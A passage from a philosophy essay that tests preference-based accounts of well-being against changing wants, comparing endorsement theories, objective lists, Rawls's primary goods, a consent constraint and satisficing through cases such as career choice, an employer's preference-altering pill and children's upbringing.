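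The original problem returns when preferences break ties in worth, as between marriage and single life. Bykvist notes that endorsement theorists may also use preferences when the worth of two lives is incommensurable, meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. Such cases are probably common. Few people think that music is objectively more worthwhile than sport, or the reverse, so the preferences of the musician and the athlete would have to settle the matter, and those preferences conflict. Ana's contradiction also returns if life at home and life abroad are equally worthwhile.

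The theorist could refuse to break ties. On the simple version, music and sport would then be equally good for the young person, because each self endorses its own life. Life abroad would be better for Ana than life at home, because she would endorse only the first. This removes both the contradiction and the dependence on the choice. But then it wouldn't matter if someone would love one worthwhile life and only mildly approve of another. Bykvist's diagonal rule would make this difference matter, but it would also give credit for strengthening attitudes to lives that people already endorse.

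People can also change their minds about the life they have led. Wilkinson (2003) argues in *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint* that no interpretation of the requirement gives sensible results in such cases. Take a monk who endorses his vocation for thirty years, then loses his faith and thinks he wasted them. If endorsement at the time is enough, those years were good for him, although he now denies it. If only his final view counts, the years lose their value when he stops believing. Final views can also be unreliable, as with poets whose judgement of their own work gets worse with age, an example Wilkinson takes from Parfit.

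Children can't endorse an upbringing in advance. Dworkin allowed that paternalism might be acceptable if the person later came to endorse it, but only within limits. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009) criticises those limits as arbitrary, but they matter because successful indoctrination also produces endorsement. Of the two philosophers Wilkinson cites as relying on later endorsement, Wayne Sumner thinks it can be genuine even after indoctrination, while George Sher requires responsiveness to reasons. By Sher's condition, a woman's love of the violin might count, however firmly her parents made her practise, if she would give up playing on learning that it was damaging her hands.

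### Fixed lists and primary goods

An objective-list theorist drops the requirement of endorsement and judges a life by goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. If these goods have fixed weights, the ranking of options doesn't depend on which one is chosen, and changing someone's wants doesn't by itself make an option better. But the theory may imply that Ana should stay at home because she has more friends there, even though she would feel nothing for her life.

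Most people would find the list more plausible if it included enjoyment. The theory's verdicts would then depend on what people are like, but part of the earlier difficulty would return. If the pill adds 8 points of enjoyment to a job that lowers its holder's achievement by 3 points, the theory implies that the person should take the job. Giving enjoyment less weight reduces this effect, but it also makes what the person cares about matter less.

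Objective-list theories of value are most useful in raising children, because they let a parent defend violin lessons without appealing to anything the child wants. But parents with different lists will disagree, and the child can't yet settle the disagreement.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a right to an open future to protect children from their parents' narrower plans by preserving options until they can choose for themselves. He also suggested that parents work with a child's natural tendencies. These can guide parents before the child has settled wants, but they leave many choices open, since a lively child with a good ear could flourish in many careers. Millum's *No right to an open future* argues that there is no compelling case for a distinctive right of this kind. He thinks any justified claims made in its name rest on the child's interests or on other uncontroversial rights.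 Parents would then need an account of those interests, and rival theories of value give different ones.

Rawls, who objected that maximising satisfaction could require people to give up their loyalties, wanted a public standard that didn't depend on such an account. He proposed comparing people's shares of what he called primary goods: liberty and opportunity, income and wealth, and the bases of self-respect. Everyone is to have the same basic liberties, as extensive as possible. Inequalities in the other goods are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off and everyone has a fair chance at the better positions.

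A person's share of income and rights stays the same when their tastes change, so the employer can't improve it with a pill. For the same reason, the young person can't use this standard to choose between music and sport if both careers offer equal shares. Rawls intended it for judging institutions, not for telling individuals how to live.

Narveson points out in *Rawls and Utilitarianism* that Rawls still understood a person's good as the satisfaction of rational desire. Primary goods therefore replace satisfaction as a public measure, but not as an account of what is good for people. Narveson argues that a utilitarian could often support similar institutions, on the usual assumption that each extra unit of income adds less satisfaction than the last. But this assumption depends on what people want. If a society taught its richer members to crave luxuries, an extra €1,000 might satisfy them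 more than before, which would weaken the utilitarian case for sharing without affecting Rawls's comparison of incomes.

The standard also needs a way of weighing one primary good against another. Rawls gave liberty priority over the others once conditions were favourable enough. Narveson notes that a utilitarian could justify strict priority only if liberty had infinite utility compared with the other goods, although he thinks a rule close to strict priority could make sense as a broad rule for institutions. For children, the standard supports schooling that widens their opportunities, but it doesn't settle whether to add violin lessons or football.

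### A constraint on changing wants

Someone who still thinks that people's good depends on their wants can instead limit how anyone may pursue it. One option is a constraint against changing people's wants without their consent, even when doing so would increase total satisfaction. The constraint would forbid drugging one employee to change their wants even if that were the only way to stop a rival from doing the same to five, whereas a goal of minimising such changes would favour it.

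The constraint gives earlier wants an authority that doesn't depend on their being the right measure of a good life. Most people think a surgeon should respect a patient's refusal of an operation even when the operation would benefit her. In the same way, staff can refuse the pill even if they would be better off after taking it. Dworkin similarly thought that a Jehovah's Witness who asks for a blood transfusion is entitled to it by his right of autonomy. Yet, as Wilkinson notes, the man is choosing against his critical interests, meaning his interests in living by his convictions about a good life.

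But value still depends on choice under this constraint, which only stops other people from exploiting that dependence. The young person who chooses between music and sport consents to either change, and still doesn't know which self's preferences to use.

The constraint also needs a narrower definition of changing someone's wants. *Liberalism and Paternalism* stresses that the law inevitably helps to shape people's convictions, many of which they hold without much reflection. A government can't get everyone's consent before it passes a law, and repealing the law would affect people's convictions too. The constraint is more workable if it covers only deliberate changes, or if it is reduced to the rules against drugs, deception and threats mentioned earlier.

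Since young children can't agree to an upbringing, no parent could obey the constraint strictly. If parents may consent on the child's behalf, the constraint does little to restrain them. It must therefore make an exception for upbringing, and something other than consent has to guide how parents raise their children.

Brandt mentions a different limit, applying desire theory only where the relevant desires are roughly stable. A desire theorist might say that these are the most frequent and important cases, and that we have to manage without the theory elsewhere. This restriction is reasonable for choices like a friend's dinner, but it excludes careers, marriage and almost all of childhood.

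### Asking only for enough

The economist Herbert Simon called choosing an option that is good enough, instead of searching for the best, "satisficing". A satisficing version of the preference principle would require only that people get enough of what they want. It can help with the choice between music and sport, because selves who disagree about which life is best may agree that both are acceptable. The table uses the earlier ratings from the young person before choosing (7 for music and 2 for sport), the musician (6 and 4) and the athlete (3 and 9), and assumes a common scale.

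| Rating that counts as enough | Young person now | Musician | Athlete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both lives | Both lives | Both lives |
| 5 | Music only | Music only | Sport only |
| 8 | Neither | Neither | Sport only |

With a threshold of 2, the young person can choose either career without deciding whose preferences count. The ranking still changes with the choice, but the principle no longer depends on it. With a threshold of 5, the selves disagree again, so this solution works only when the standard is low enough for all of them to accept both lives. It also permits choices that seem needlessly bad. If a doctor could remove all of a patient's pain with no drawback, it would be strange to say that the doctor may stop once the patient has enough relief.

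Satisficing also weakens the incentive to reshape people's wants, since an employer whose staff are satisfied enough gains nothing from the pill. But the incentive remains for people below the threshold. Suppose a landless labourer rates her life at 1 and the threshold is 5. Persuading her to expect less may be cheaper than giving her land, and either would satisfy the principle. People with the least are most exposed to this, and their adapted wants gave Sen and Nussbaum reason to distrust satisfaction as a measure.

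A minimum share of primary goods would prevent this, because lowering the labourer's expectations doesn't give her any land or income. But the minimum may not be achievable. Rawls said his principles guarantee a satisfactory minimum, and Narveson replied that no theory of justice can guarantee one, because what the worst-off can get depends on things like the weather.

Parents who only have to give their child a good enough life don't have to raise the most easily satisfied adult they can, and they may choose either violin lessons or football. But if "good enough" means only that the adult is satisfied later, they could meet the standard by teaching the child to want very little. To rule that out, the standard needs a minimum that doesn't depend on the wants the parents create, such as being able to read, having friends and knowing about more than one way to live.
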